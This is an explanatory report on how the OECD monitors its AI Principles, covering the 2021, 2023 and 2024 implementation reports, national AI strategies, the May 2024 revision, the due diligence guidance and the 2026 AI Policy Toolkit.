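# How the OECD monitors its AI Principles: the implementation reports of 2021, 2023 and 2024

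## What did governments agree to, and how does the OECD follow it up?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. Governments use it to compare policies, collect statistics and agree on common standards. On 22 May 2019 its governing Council adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation centres on the ten OECD AI Principles, five on how anyone who builds or uses AI should act and five on what governments should do. A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

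The OECD has since produced three reports, in 2021, 2023 and 2024, on how governments carry out the Recommendation. All three are based largely on what governments told the OECD.

### What adherence means

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is not legally binding, unlike an OECD Council Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. According to its notes, a Recommendation is a political commitment, and other governments may expect adherents to do their best to carry it out. The adherents are all OECD members and the non-members that chose to join the Recommendation.

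The wording gives adherents a lot of discretion. Under principle 2.1, for instance, governments "should consider" long-term public investment in AI research, which they could do without investing anything. The text repeatedly uses the qualifier "as appropriate". It sets no spending target, no deadline for national action and no penalty for inaction, so whoever monitors the Recommendation first has to decide what would count as carrying it out.

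| Principle | Main content |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI for the benefit of people and the planet |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values (with fairness and privacy) | Respect rights throughout a system's life; provide safeguards such as human oversight |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; let those it harms challenge the output |
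| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse; be able to override or retire them |
| 1.5 Accountability | Keep data and decisions traceable; manage risk at every phase |
| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Consider public funding, and encourage private funding, for research, open tools and open datasets |
| 2.2 Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem | Provide access to data, computing power, networks and know-how |
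| 2.3 Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI | Consider controlled trials of AI systems; review and adapt regulation |
| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Teach skills; support workers whom AI displaces |
| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Work together on technical standards and comparable indicators |

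These have been the headings since the Council revised the text in May 2024, except that 1.2 is slightly shortened here. The three reports use the 2019 headings, some of which were shorter (1.2 was "Human-centred values and fairness").

The two halves of the table present different monitoring problems. Governments can carry out 2.1 to 2.5 themselves, by spending money or passing laws. The first five principles depend mostly on companies and other organisations that develop or run AI systems, and a government can only promote them, require them by law, or follow them in its own use of AI. Under 2.5, governments should also gather the evidence needed to assess progress.

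### Who has joined

Forty-two countries adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists them as the 36 OECD members at the time and six non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania). Colombia and Costa Rica later joined the OECD. The OECD's five-year report to the Council (2024) lists 46 adherents as of December 2023, comprising 38 members and eight non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine). China and India, both in the G20, were not among them.

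The European Union joined in May 2024. The European Commission had announced in April that it would declare adherence at the OECD's ministerial meeting of 2–3 May, and national delegations raised no reservations, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025. It was one of ten adherents from outside the OECD's membership, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which makes 48 adherents in all. The OECD's overview page still gave the number as 47 in January 2026. That equals the previous 46 adherents plus the EU, so the page had probably not been updated to include Saudi Arabia.

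### Who has to report, and when

In 2019 the Council instructed its Digital Policy Committee to monitor the Recommendation and report back by May 2024, five years after adoption. The committee met that deadline. The closing paragraph of the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires the committee to report again by 3 May 2029, five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that. Each report must cover how far governments have implemented the Recommendation, how widely they have made it known, and whether it is still relevant.

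Ten years is a long interval between reports on AI. The OECD had to rewrite its definition of an AI system in November 2023, four and a half years after adopting it, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate content. But the committee can report sooner, and the 2021 and 2023 reports both came out before the first deadline.

Several bodies share the work, and their names are easy to mix up:

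- The Council, where the member governments sit, adopts and revises the Recommendation and receives the formal reports.
- The Digital Policy Committee (DPC) consists of government delegates and carries the duty to report. Older documents use its former name, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP).
- The Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) sits under the DPC and prepares the monitoring. The DPC created it in March 2022. The group of more than 50 experts who worked out the principles in 2018–19 had the same abbreviation.
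- The secretariat is the OECD's permanent staff. Its members run the database and draft reports.
- The OECD.AI Network of Experts, which dates from February 2020, is an informal group from government, business, universities and civil society. It advises the OECD.

In July 2024 the OECD combined its AI work with that of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a separate group of governments. The combined partnership has 46 members, according to the OECD's history page. Its membership differs from the list of adherents to the AI Principles.

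### From a survey to a database

The OECD began tracking national AI policies in 2020. Each participating government names a national contact point, an official who reports its policies. Twice a year, the OECD invites these officials to fill in a survey on national and regional developments. They enter each policy initiative separately, state which policy instruments it uses, and give details such as its description, budget and target groups. An initiative can be a national strategy, a law, a bill, a research fund, a guideline, a training programme or a new public body, and each counts as one in the total, whatever its size.

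The OECD's entry on Uruguay's national AI strategy, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030* (2025), is an example of what this process produces. According to its log, the contact point added the strategy on 9 July 2025 and an OECD analyst updated it on 14 August. The form has questions on who developed the strategy, who is to carry it out, how the government consulted outsiders and how ministries coordinate. The answer under budget is "Not available". According to the answers under evaluation, the strategy has been evaluated but the results are not public. Uruguay was not an adherent when it published the strategy, and the database extends well beyond the governments that accepted the Recommendation.

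The entries go into a public database on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the organisation's AI policy website, and can be searched by country or type of policy. The OECD rebuilt the database in 2025 and renamed it the Policy Navigator. New submissions now appear on the site immediately. OECD analysts and the contact points review and validate the entries, with a validation round for contact points twice a year. The documentation for the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, a 2026 tool that draws on the database, makes clear that staff do not vet submissions for effectiveness, so validation does not mean that a policy works.

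The database has grown a great deal, but unevenly. *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021) reported that it covered over 60 countries. By May 2023, governments had reported more than 1,000 initiatives from over 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. The total had barely changed by January 2024, when it was 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them reported by the 46 adherents and the EU. When the OECD introduced the Policy Navigator in 2025, it announced over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. By 2026 there were 2,297, from more than 80 jurisdictions.

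Some of that last jump comes from better data collection rather than new lawmaking, though it is hard to tell how much. Before releasing the 2026 toolkit, the OECD ran a focused search for initiatives missing from the database and added them, so that each policy option would have at least a few examples from different regions.

### How the OECD made the three reports

The 2021 report came out of the expert network, which set up a working group on national AI policies in June 2020. A vice-chair of the CDEP and a deputy director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centred AI chaired the group, which discussed 24 case studies over ten 90-minute online meetings. The speaker was often an official from the ministry or agency in charge of the policy. For example, a German economics ministry official presented the German strategy, and an official from the United Kingdom's Office for AI explained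 how that country coordinated and monitored its own strategy. The group also heard from companies, researchers and a trade union body, and from a speaker at China's science ministry, although China had not accepted the Recommendation.

Three members of the secretariat wrote the text, using the meetings and the database. The CDEP approved it on 15 April 2021, almost a year before AIGO existed. Galindo-Romero and colleagues list the tenth meeting as 11 May 2021, after that approval, so at most nine meetings can have shaped the approved version.

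This first report covered only the five recommendations to governments and left out the five values-based principles. Its main audience was national policymakers, and it followed the stages of policymaking: designing a policy, carrying it out, monitoring it, and working with other countries. It was meant to identify good practices and common difficulties through case studies, not to assess how each adherent performed.

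The working party was in place by the time of the second report, *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on* (2023), which the OECD filed in AIGO's document series. This report relied more on the database than the 2021 report had, and took stock of initiatives that countries had reported by May 2023. It gave policy examples for all ten principles, covering the values-based ones for the first time. The stated purpose of the examples was to help policymakers learn from one another. The report also covered national AI strategies, the bodies that oversee them, and the different ways countries were starting to regulate AI. As in 2021, the committee approved the report.

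The five-year report of 24 April 2024 is the one the Council asked for in 2019. The DPC prepared it through AIGO, using the database as it stood in January 2024, the two earlier reports, and a questionnaire sent to AIGO delegates in December 2023. Because the survey of policies could not cover everything the Council wanted to know, the OECD used the questionnaire to ask what made the principles hard to implement, whether they were still relevant, and what governments had done to publicise them at home. The OECD also reused questions on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI models from an earlier questionnaire for the G7's Hiroshima Process, a set of talks on generative AI among seven large economies.

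This is a lighter procedure than the OECD sometimes uses. For its second report on public procurement, the secretariat sent adherents a dedicated survey in 2024, asked individual respondents to clarify doubtful answers, and used measures such as the percentage of adherents that had adopted a given practice (OECD, 2025, annual update on standard-setting). For AI, the OECD relied mainly on the running database and supplemented it with the December questionnaire.

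The five-year report was also meant to support changes to the Recommendation itself, and the OECD worked on the two documents in parallel. According to the Council of the European Union, the DPC approved the revised text on 4 April 2024. The report is dated 24 April, and ministers adopted the revision on 3 May.

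## What did the reports find about national AI strategies and policies?

Canada, Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom were among the first countries to write a national AI strategy, around 2017, according to Galindo-Romero and colleagues. Denmark, France, Germany, Korea, Russia and the United States followed in 2018 and 2019, and Bulgaria, Egypt, Hungary, Poland and Spain in 2020. By January 2024, according to the OECD's five-year report, 41 of the 46 adherents had a strategy and three more were preparing one, leaving two with neither.

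The word "strategy" covers very different kinds of documents. The American strategy was a presidential executive order issued in 2019. Sweden published a "national approach" the same year, which set a general direction and provided a basis for later priorities. Galindo-Romero and colleagues list the United Kingdom among the pioneers of 2017, yet also report that the AI Council, a group of outside advisers to the government, recommended in January 2021 that the country adopt a national AI strategy. The figure of 41 is therefore best read as the number of governments with some overall plan for AI, whatever its detail or force.

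The plans also differ in their ambitions. Korea aimed to rank among the top three countries for digital competitiveness and the top ten for quality of life. Germany wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a recognised mark of quality, which is much harder to check than a ranking.

Governments usually consulted experts before writing a strategy, and some consulted much more widely. In 2017, France's prime minister asked the mathematician Cédric Villani to examine the country's AI policies, and the government consulted over 400 experts. Chile held 69 regional workshops and 15 webinars between February 2020 and January 2021, and more than 7,000 people attended the webinars. Any group could also organise its own workshop and send the results to the government.

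For the five-year report, the OECD compared national AI strategies with its AI Principles. Most strategies covered all five recommendations to governments, and research and skills were among the main priorities. Most also addressed inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness. This overlap is weaker evidence of OECD influence than it may seem, because almost any government planning for AI would want research and trained people.

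### Who runs a strategy

AI policy concerns many ministries at once, so somebody has to coordinate it. The reports describe four main arrangements:

- **A dedicated AI office.** The United Kingdom set up its Office for AI in 2019 as the central AI policy team in government.
- **An existing ministry.** Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications drew up the national strategy.
- **An interministerial committee.** Egypt created a National Council for AI, with the communications minister at its head.
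- **An expert advisory council.** Canada's Advisory Council on AI, which dates from 2019, brings together researchers and business leaders. It advises the government and does not run the strategy itself.

Countries often combine several of these arrangements. The United Kingdom had an advisory council and a separate centre for data ethics alongside its Office for AI. By 2021, at least ten countries had more than one ministry coordinating AI policy. In Germany, for example, the ministries for research, the economy and labour produced the strategy jointly.

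Governments can also give responsibility to bodies outside the ministries. In Sweden, three ministries set AI policy and independent agencies carry it out, so the enterprise ministry created a research grant and the innovation agency Vinnova decides who gets it. Canada went further in 2017 by having CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation, implement its CAD 125 million strategy.

Lynne Parker, who headed the US National AI Initiative Office, told the OECD's expert group in March 2021 that coordinating the federal agencies involved in AI research was difficult. She thought that support from both the president and Congress had helped greatly in carrying out policies. She was assessing her own government, and the 2021 report does not test her view by comparing the US with countries that lacked such support.

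### Research, data, computing and skills

According to the five-year report, adherents had reported about 290 policy initiatives under research (principle 2.1), 400 under data and computing (2.2) and over 200 under skills (2.4). These add up to roughly 890, but adherents and the EU had reported only 850 initiatives across all ten principles, so the OECD must have counted some under more than one. For example, a national strategy that covers research, data and skills could appear in all three figures. The figures give a rough idea of where governments are active but don't measure how much they are doing.

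Budgets would be a better measure of effort, but the available ones are hard to compare. Galindo-Romero and colleagues gave three examples in 2021:

- The United States had spent at least USD 1 billion a year on AI research outside defence since 2020.
- The EU had committed EUR 1.5 billion over two years through its Horizon 2020 research programme. It expected another EUR 20 billion in 2020 from companies and member states.
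- Canada's federal and provincial governments had dedicated CAD 300 million, or about USD 227 million, to AI research for 2017–22.

These figures are hard to compare because they cover periods of different lengths, and the EU's commitment leaves out what its member states spend. The five-year report, published three years later, had newer figures with the same problem. France had allocated EUR 445 million for 2018–22, the EU was providing EUR 1 billion a year for AI, and the US government had requested USD 1.8 billion for non-defence AI research in 2023. Because the 2023 US figure is a request rather than actual spending, the US figures alone do not show that the budget nearly doubled.

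Many governments used their AI funding to found national research institutes or link existing ones into networks. Canada has three national AI institutes, Germany has six centres of excellence, and Italy created a network of universities, research bodies and companies in 2022. Brazil, Egypt and Peru also set up national centres.

The 2021 report found that governments were building central collections of public datasets, such as anonymised health records and satellite images. By 2024 several had also set up "data spaces", shared systems through which organisations in a field such as health can exchange data. Others were paying for language resources, because developers need large amounts of text to build models that work well in a given language. Denmark, for instance, has a project to collect Danish text, and Israel planned datasets and tools for Hebrew and Arabic.

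By the time of the five-year report, half of the adherents and the EU had reported policy instruments for AI computing and research infrastructure. Some of these, including ones in Finland and Japan, pay for supercomputers. Canada, Israel and the United States were trying to give researchers and start-ups better access to computing power, while Korea and the United States were also supporting domestic chip supply.

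The skills initiatives consist mainly of formal education and lifelong learning, and many are for people who will develop AI systems. Australia and Israel fund scholarships for postgraduate students. Ten Swedish universities collaborate on AI courses for people already working, and Singapore has a professional qualification for AI engineers. Korea produced textbooks on AI ethics for schoolchildren, with manuals for their teachers. Measures for workers whose jobs AI may change were far less common in both 2021 and 2024.

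### One AI law, or rules for each sector

In January 2021, no mandatory instrument regulated AI systems specifically, according to Galindo-Romero and colleagues. Governments relied mostly on ethics frameworks, voluntary processes and technical standards, but binding rules existed for particular uses. Germany, for example, had since June 2017 allowed drivers to hand control to automated driving systems on public roads.

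Two approaches to broader regulation had emerged by 2023. According to ComplexDiscovery's *OECD Finds Countries Making Progress Implementing AI Principles, But Challenges Remain*, a summary of the OECD's 2023 report, the EU and Canada had proposed comprehensive AI laws, while the United States and China oversaw AI sector by sector. The OECD's five-year report made the same distinction and added more governments to each group. The table shows the two groups as of April 2024.

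| Government | Instrument | Approach | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, in the last stages of adoption | One law for all sectors | Bans uses with "unacceptable" risk; requires checks on high-risk systems before sale and monitoring afterwards |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill | One law for all sectors | Aims to reduce harm and bias from "high-impact" systems |
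| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | One law for all sectors | Sorts systems by risk; creates a supervisory authority and rules on civil liability |
| United Kingdom | White paper, 2023 | Sector by sector | Sets non-binding principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields |
| Israel | Draft white paper, 2022 | Sector by sector | Sets non-binding ethical principles; calls for sector rules that start from risk assessment |
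| United States | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022; executive order, 2023 | Sector by sector | Sets five non-binding principles; orders work on safety and security standards |

Canada's bill has since lapsed, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

The two approaches are more similar than their labels suggest. The British principles and the five in the American blueprint all apply to every sector. The main difference is that the EU, Canada and Brazil wanted to put general requirements for AI into a single binding law, whereas the United Kingdom and Israel let each sector's regulators decide what the principles require.

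Governments in both camps also use some of the same tools, including ethical guidelines and regulatory sandboxes. The European Commission's expert group wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI before the Commission proposed its law, and Australia and Japan had written their own by early 2021, when neither had a general AI law. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under an authority's supervision when it does not fit easily into existing law. Norway's data protection authority opened one in 2020. Brazil's bill would promote sandboxes, and Israel's strategy also relies on regulatory experiments. The sandbox that Spain created with the European Commission in 2022 also tested the future AI Act on real AI applications, so that officials could see how the rules worked in practice and suggest changes or guidance.

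Some of the firmest rules described in the five-year report apply to governments. Canadian federal institutions must complete and publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Dutch public authorities must assess the effects of their algorithms on fundamental rights. These rules matter because the values-based principles otherwise depend heavily on what companies do.

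### Where others adopted the OECD's wording

Under Principle 2.5, governments should work together on AI. By 2024 they were doing so through joint research, the G7's Hiroshima Process and trade agreements, such as the one Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. The OECD's most tangible contribution to common rules has been its definition of an AI system.

Under the version that the Council adopted in November 2023, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD lists five purposes for the revision:

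- to clarify that a system's objectives may be explicit or implicit;
- to stress the role of input, which can come from people or machines;
- to make clear that systems generating "content" are covered;
- to replace "real" environments with "physical" ones, for clarity and to match other international texts;
- to reflect the fact that some systems go on changing after deployment.

The EU used the updated definition in its AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used it in its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Such a definition determines which systems a law applies to, so although the Recommendation is not binding, its wording helps to determine who has legal duties under the AI Act in 27 countries. The convention will bind the states that become parties to it. The Council of Europe also used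 the OECD's simplified description of the life cycle of an AI system, which was still only a proposal for the revised Recommendation when the convention was finalised in mid-March 2024.

In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, which gives organisations guidance on how to identify and manage risks. It builds on the OECD's principles and on the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems. An early version of that classification, in the 2021 report, had four dimensions: the context in which a system operates, its data and input, the type of model, and its task and output. The classification is meant to help assess risk according to use, since a mistake by a translation system usually matters less than one by a system that detects diseases.

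Several governments told the OECD that they had used the principles in their national strategies. Korea incorporated them into its strategy, its ethical standards and its plan for trustworthy AI. Italy reported that its strategic programme for 2022–24 implements them, and Türkiye reported that it had integrated them into its strategy. Lithuania included some of them. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the definition, which anyone can check by comparing the AI Act's definition with the OECD's. A government can refer to the principles in its strategy without having changed any policy because of them.

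### EU member states at the end of 2024

The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, released on 10 November 2025, has more recent and more detailed information about EU countries. The European Commission co-operated on the review and paid for it, according to the Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*. The review measures countries against the EU's own 2018 AI plan, last revised in 2021, rather than the OECD AI Principles, but it covers many of the same topics, including strategies, research, data, computing and skills.

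The method was more thorough than the one behind the five-year report. The OECD sent a survey to all 27 member states between July and October 2024, and all of them answered. OECD staff then interviewed officials from 23 countries online, which let them ask about gaps and inconsistencies in the answers. The staff also did desk research and had national authorities check the country notes. Even so, the answers varied a lot in depth, and Estonia's contained too little for a full country note.

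By December 2024, 24 of the 27 member states (about 89%) had a national AI strategy, the same share as among the OECD's adherents at the start of the year. The other three were preparing one. The countries now differ more in how they fund AI than in whether they have a strategy. Only 12 of the 27 had a dedicated budget for their strategy, while the others funded AI through individual ministries and programmes, or as part of wider digital plans.

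Most governments had updated their strategies since 2021 or were reviewing them, partly because of generative AI. The newer versions put more emphasis on infrastructure and on getting businesses to use AI. The OECD's other findings include:

- **Data and computing.** Fifteen countries had a national data strategy. Governments were investing more in supercomputers and secure cloud services, often through joint EU programmes.
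- **Research.** More than half had set up national or regional centres of excellence in AI, though cooperation across borders remained limited.
- **Skills.** At least 14 had national strategies that treat AI literacy as a main element, and 12 reported structured training schemes specifically for AI. About a quarter had programmes to attract or keep AI researchers and postgraduates, but only one reported helping employers outside universities to recruit AI specialists.
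- **Use by government.** Sixteen named AI in the public sector as a priority in their strategies. Across 24 countries the OECD counted 91 initiatives, for purposes such as automating office work and tax administration.
- **Environment.** Fifteen had initiatives that use AI for goals such as energy efficiency. Seven reported measures to reduce the environmental footprint of AI itself.
- **Evaluation.** More than half said that they had evaluated their strategies, but few had published the results.

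National authorities also told the OECD that they valued the EU plan's general goals but wanted more practical guidance on reaching them. Adherents had made much the same complaint about the OECD's own principles a year earlier.

Ireland is an example of a country with an AI strategy but no budget for it. The government published *AI – Here for Good* in July 2021, almost two years after a public consultation. Its seven objectives range from public trust in AI to wider use by companies and public services. According to the OECD's country note, the government issued a progress report in 2023 and an updated strategy in November 2024. The update added plans for implementing the EU AI Act, a regulatory sandbox and a campaign to tell small businesses about the benefits of AI.

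Ireland combines several of the arrangements described earlier. The enterprise department leads the AI strategy, while the prime minister's department leads the broader digital strategy and chairs a group of senior officials that monitors AI. An AI Advisory Council, which first met in January 2024, gives the government independent advice.

Ireland funds AI without a dedicated budget. Its science foundation put EUR 197 million into AI research between 2018 and 2023, including EUR 131 million for research centres and EUR 26 million for centres that train postgraduates. A separate innovation fund gave a total of EUR 162.5 million to 46 projects involving AI, machine learning or robotics. But it is hard to work out total AI spending from such figures. In May 2024 the government announced EUR 230 million for six research centres without saying how much was for AI, and the OECD's country note gives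 no funding figure for the public service data strategy.

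## Which gaps did the reports find, and what did the OECD do about them?

In its five-year report, the OECD gives a short verdict on each of the ten principles. It reports evidence of progress on all ten, and the verdict on skills and jobs (2.4) is the only one in which it adds that governments need to do more. The other gaps are easy to miss because the OECD mentions them in passing among long lists of national policies.

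### Gaps in national policy

In 2024, the OECD described systems for monitoring and evaluating national AI strategies as "still rare", though it expected them to spread as strategies matured. It gave the example of Canada, which has observatories for this purpose.

The 2021 report by Galindo-Romero and colleagues has only about five pages in its chapter on evaluation methods and monitoring exercises, compared with 32 on carrying out policies. They also listed AI observatories in France, Germany, Italy, Quebec and the Flemish part of Belgium, but a government can use an observatory to follow AI research and business use without checking whether its strategy made a difference. Evaluation may have become more common since, given how many EU member states reported it at the end of 2024.

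Computing power was another gap. Many adherents had policies on it, but few had worked out how much capacity their country had and how much it needed. The OECD gave only two examples of such assessments, a Canadian one from 2020 and a British review from 2023. Without this information, a government can pay for a new supercomputer when the problem is that start-ups can't use the existing ones. The OECD advised adherents to assess their needs first and then write a national plan for AI computing, or include one in their AI strategy.

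The OECD also acknowledged that public budgets for AI research are hard to compare. It had been working on the problem since at least 2021, when an OECD staff member spoke to the expert group about measuring how much publicly funded research involves AI.

The gap on jobs was probably the most serious, since it is the one the OECD included in a verdict. Governments were doing little to track how AI affects employment or to help workers through the change. The OECD wanted them to monitor the number and quality of jobs, and who gets them. Even its examples of monitoring are weak. It cites an American advisory board on the skills gap, the 2023 US executive order and a Singaporean guide to redesigning jobs, but as the OECD describes them, none measures AI's effect on employment.

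According to the same assessment, AI at work needed more regulation. Many countries already had relevant laws, such as those on discrimination, workplace safety and workers' privacy. A few had gone further. Spain, for instance, requires transparency about AI systems that influence working conditions or employment status, and the EU AI Act treats some recruitment systems as high-risk.

### What governments found difficult

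In the December 2023 questionnaire, most adherents said that joining the Recommendation had helped them, for example by giving them a basis for national policy. Some also had difficulties, mainly in turning the values-based principles into concrete measures, because the principles are so broad. Before an official can apply "fairness" to a system that screens benefit claims, for instance, somebody must decide which groups to compare, how large a difference between them is acceptable and who checks the results, since the Recommendation leaves all of that open. Adherents also said they lacked technical knowledge of AI, as well as money for policy work and investment.

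Several adherents thought the principles were not enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation. One wanted more work on whether the principles are effective, particularly against risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). This concern is more basic than the complaint about breadth, because detailed guidance on following the principles is useful only if following them reduces the risk.

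Adherents asked the OECD to provide, among other things:

- detailed guidelines for sectors such as healthcare and finance, and for groups such as developers and users;
- technical standards and certification processes that put the principles into practice;
- training and workshops for policymakers, and case studies of successful policies;
- help with drafting and reviewing national AI policies;
- guidance on due diligence for businesses;
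- a way of monitoring and reporting progress, including benchmarking.

The OECD already offered an online catalogue of over 700 tools and methods for making AI trustworthy, including 34 specifically for generative AI. Officials using it still had to work out which ones suited their case.

### The revision of May 2024

The OECD also reviewed the Recommendation itself. It considered the text fit for purpose overall but proposed changes, many of them because of generative AI. The table compares the main proposals with the revised text, which ministers adopted on 3 May 2024.

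| Subject | Proposal in the five-year report | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation (1.2) | Mention the need to address them | Included, if AI amplifies them; adds respect for freedom of expression |
| Information integrity (1.4) | Call for mechanisms to strengthen it | Included "where technically feasible"; adds respect for freedom of expression |
| Misuse (1.2) | Call for safeguards against misuse, deliberate or not, and against uses outside the intended purpose | Included; safeguards should suit the context and the state of the art |
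| Harmful systems (1.4) | Be able to override, repair or decommission them | Included; adds "as appropriate" and "safely" |
| Responsible business conduct (1.5) | Refer to it, and to co-operation with suppliers, users and others | Included; co-operation is "as appropriate" |
| Environmental sustainability (1.1) | Refer to it specifically | Included as one of the principle's goals |
| Traceability and risk management | Move from safety (1.4) to accountability (1.5) | Moved |
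| Risks to manage (1.5) | Specify "harmful" bias; add labour and intellectual property rights | Included |

"Information integrity" here means that people can still get accurate information from a variety of sources. The OECD moved risk management because such management applies to all the values-based principles, not only to safety. Under the new text, a company should manage risks to privacy or workers' rights as systematically as it manages the risk of an accident.

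The revised text includes all of these proposals, and most of the differences are qualifiers. Some qualifiers protect other rights, while "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible" give companies and governments more discretion. The DPC had approved the revised text before the date of the report, so the proposals are probably a summary of changes that delegates had already agreed. The differences are therefore not evidence that ministers weakened the proposals at the last minute.

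The OECD changed the transparency principle (1.3) more than the report suggested. It had proposed only "some clarifications" about the information that companies and others should provide. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an AI system should get plain information on the factors and logic behind its output, so that they could challenge it. The new text extends plain explanations to everyone the system affects and adds the sources of data, but only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge an output should still get information that enables them to do so, but that information no longer has to be in plain language or cover the system's logic.

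The change on the environment is smaller than the discussion behind it. The five-year report covers AI's energy and water use, and the OECD wanted readers to understand principle 1.1 as support for energy-efficient AI, but the adopted text mentions neither energy nor water.

The request for work on frontier AI had a limited effect on the text, which has no separate provisions for such systems. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024), a blog post about the revision, describes the principles as addressing "tangible" risks such as misuse and privacy violations rather than hypothetical scenarios. The clause on overriding harmful systems is a partial exception, because the OECD proposed it in response to discussions about humans losing control of AI, including those at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

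The revision did little about the gaps in national policy. Principle 2.4 now mentions social protection for workers who lose their jobs, but it does not recommend that governments track AI's effect on employment. Principle 2.2 mentions computing infrastructure but does not recommend assessing national needs. The OECD had not proposed such clauses. Instead, the revised Recommendation instructs the DPC to develop further practical guidance.

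### Guidance for companies

The OECD took almost two years to meet the request for guidance on due diligence. Due diligence here means that a company looks for harm that its activities or business relationships might cause, tries to prevent or reduce it, and accounts for what it has done. The DPC and the OECD's Investment Committee approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026 (OECD, 2026). It came out on 19 February (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026).

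The OECD wrote the Guidance to help companies that develop or use AI follow both the AI Principles and the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, an older set of standards on responsible business conduct. The OECD also wanted the Guidance to be consistent with other frameworks for managing AI risk, which should help companies that operate in several countries. An online tool for comparing national frameworks with the Guidance was due in mid-2026, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a news item from the AusNCP, the Australian government office that promotes the multinational guidelines.

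The Guidance creates no legal duties. OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, had campaigned for stronger wording for two years. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it criticises the final text for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. It still considers the Guidance useful because it applies the OECD's risk-based approach to AI.

### The AI Policy Toolkit

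The OECD released the first version of its AI Policy Toolkit, an interactive website for governments, in June 2026. Ministers had initiated the work a year earlier. In the OECD's (2026) launch post, the author argues that agreeing on principles is rarely the hardest part, and that policymakers have more trouble finding comparable examples of how other countries made them work.

The Toolkit has a questionnaire for identifying gaps in national policy and an AI-powered search for examples from other countries. The questionnaire has six parts, or "pillars":

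- governance and institutions;
- research, investment and commercialisation;
- energy, connectivity and compute;
- data governance;
- adoption and use;
- human capital and education.

Several of the gaps from 2024 come up in it, including access to computing power, labour market monitoring and the measurement of impact.

The OECD's documentation includes the example of a digital ministry in an emerging economy that is updating its national AI strategy. With the details of how the Toolkit works filled in, the process goes roughly like this:

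1. The team selects its country and two pillars, governance and human capital. Each pillar takes about 15 to 30 minutes.
2. For each policy option, the team chooses "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". The questions start with basics, such as whether there is a strategy, and move on to oversight and evaluation.
3. The results show that the country has an AI strategy and a national AI body, but no formal oversight mechanism and no AI skills programme for public sector workers.
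4. The team searches for examples of both. The Toolkit shows up to three per policy priority from the country's own United Nations regional group, or up to ten from around the world.
5. The team can open a document and ask questions about it, such as who funds an oversight body. The answer appears beside the relevant pages, so that the team can check it.
6. If an example looks promising, the team can contact the organisation responsible or that country's national contact point.

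Three language models screen each example for relevance, and OECD analysts review the doubtful cases. The Toolkit does not rank countries, recommend policies or draft them. The ministry in the example would still have to decide what powers to give its oversight body and find the money for it.

The questionnaire combines "No" and "Don't know" into a single answer, so an apparent gap in policy may only mean that the official doesn't know about an existing policy. The OECD also left out policy priorities for which it had no relevant examples, so a ministry can't use the first version to discover a need that no government in the database has addressed. However, the OECD publishes a list of the missing priorities.

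The FAQ page for the OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit* lists further limits at launch. The Toolkit was available only in English and had no pillars for sectors such as healthcare or agriculture, although adherents had asked for help with specific sectors two years earlier. For some priorities, it had too few examples from poorer countries and from outside the OECD, even though it was meant partly for emerging economies. New entries in the Policy Navigator did not yet appear in the Toolkit automatically. The AI component can produce false statements, so the OECD advises users to check its answers before making important decisions.

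The OECD released the Toolkit before finishing its third component, a set of factsheets on how to implement policies. It had tried out parts of the design in workshops but had not formally tested the whole system, and it planned beta tests for the second half of 2026.

### Strategies and practice

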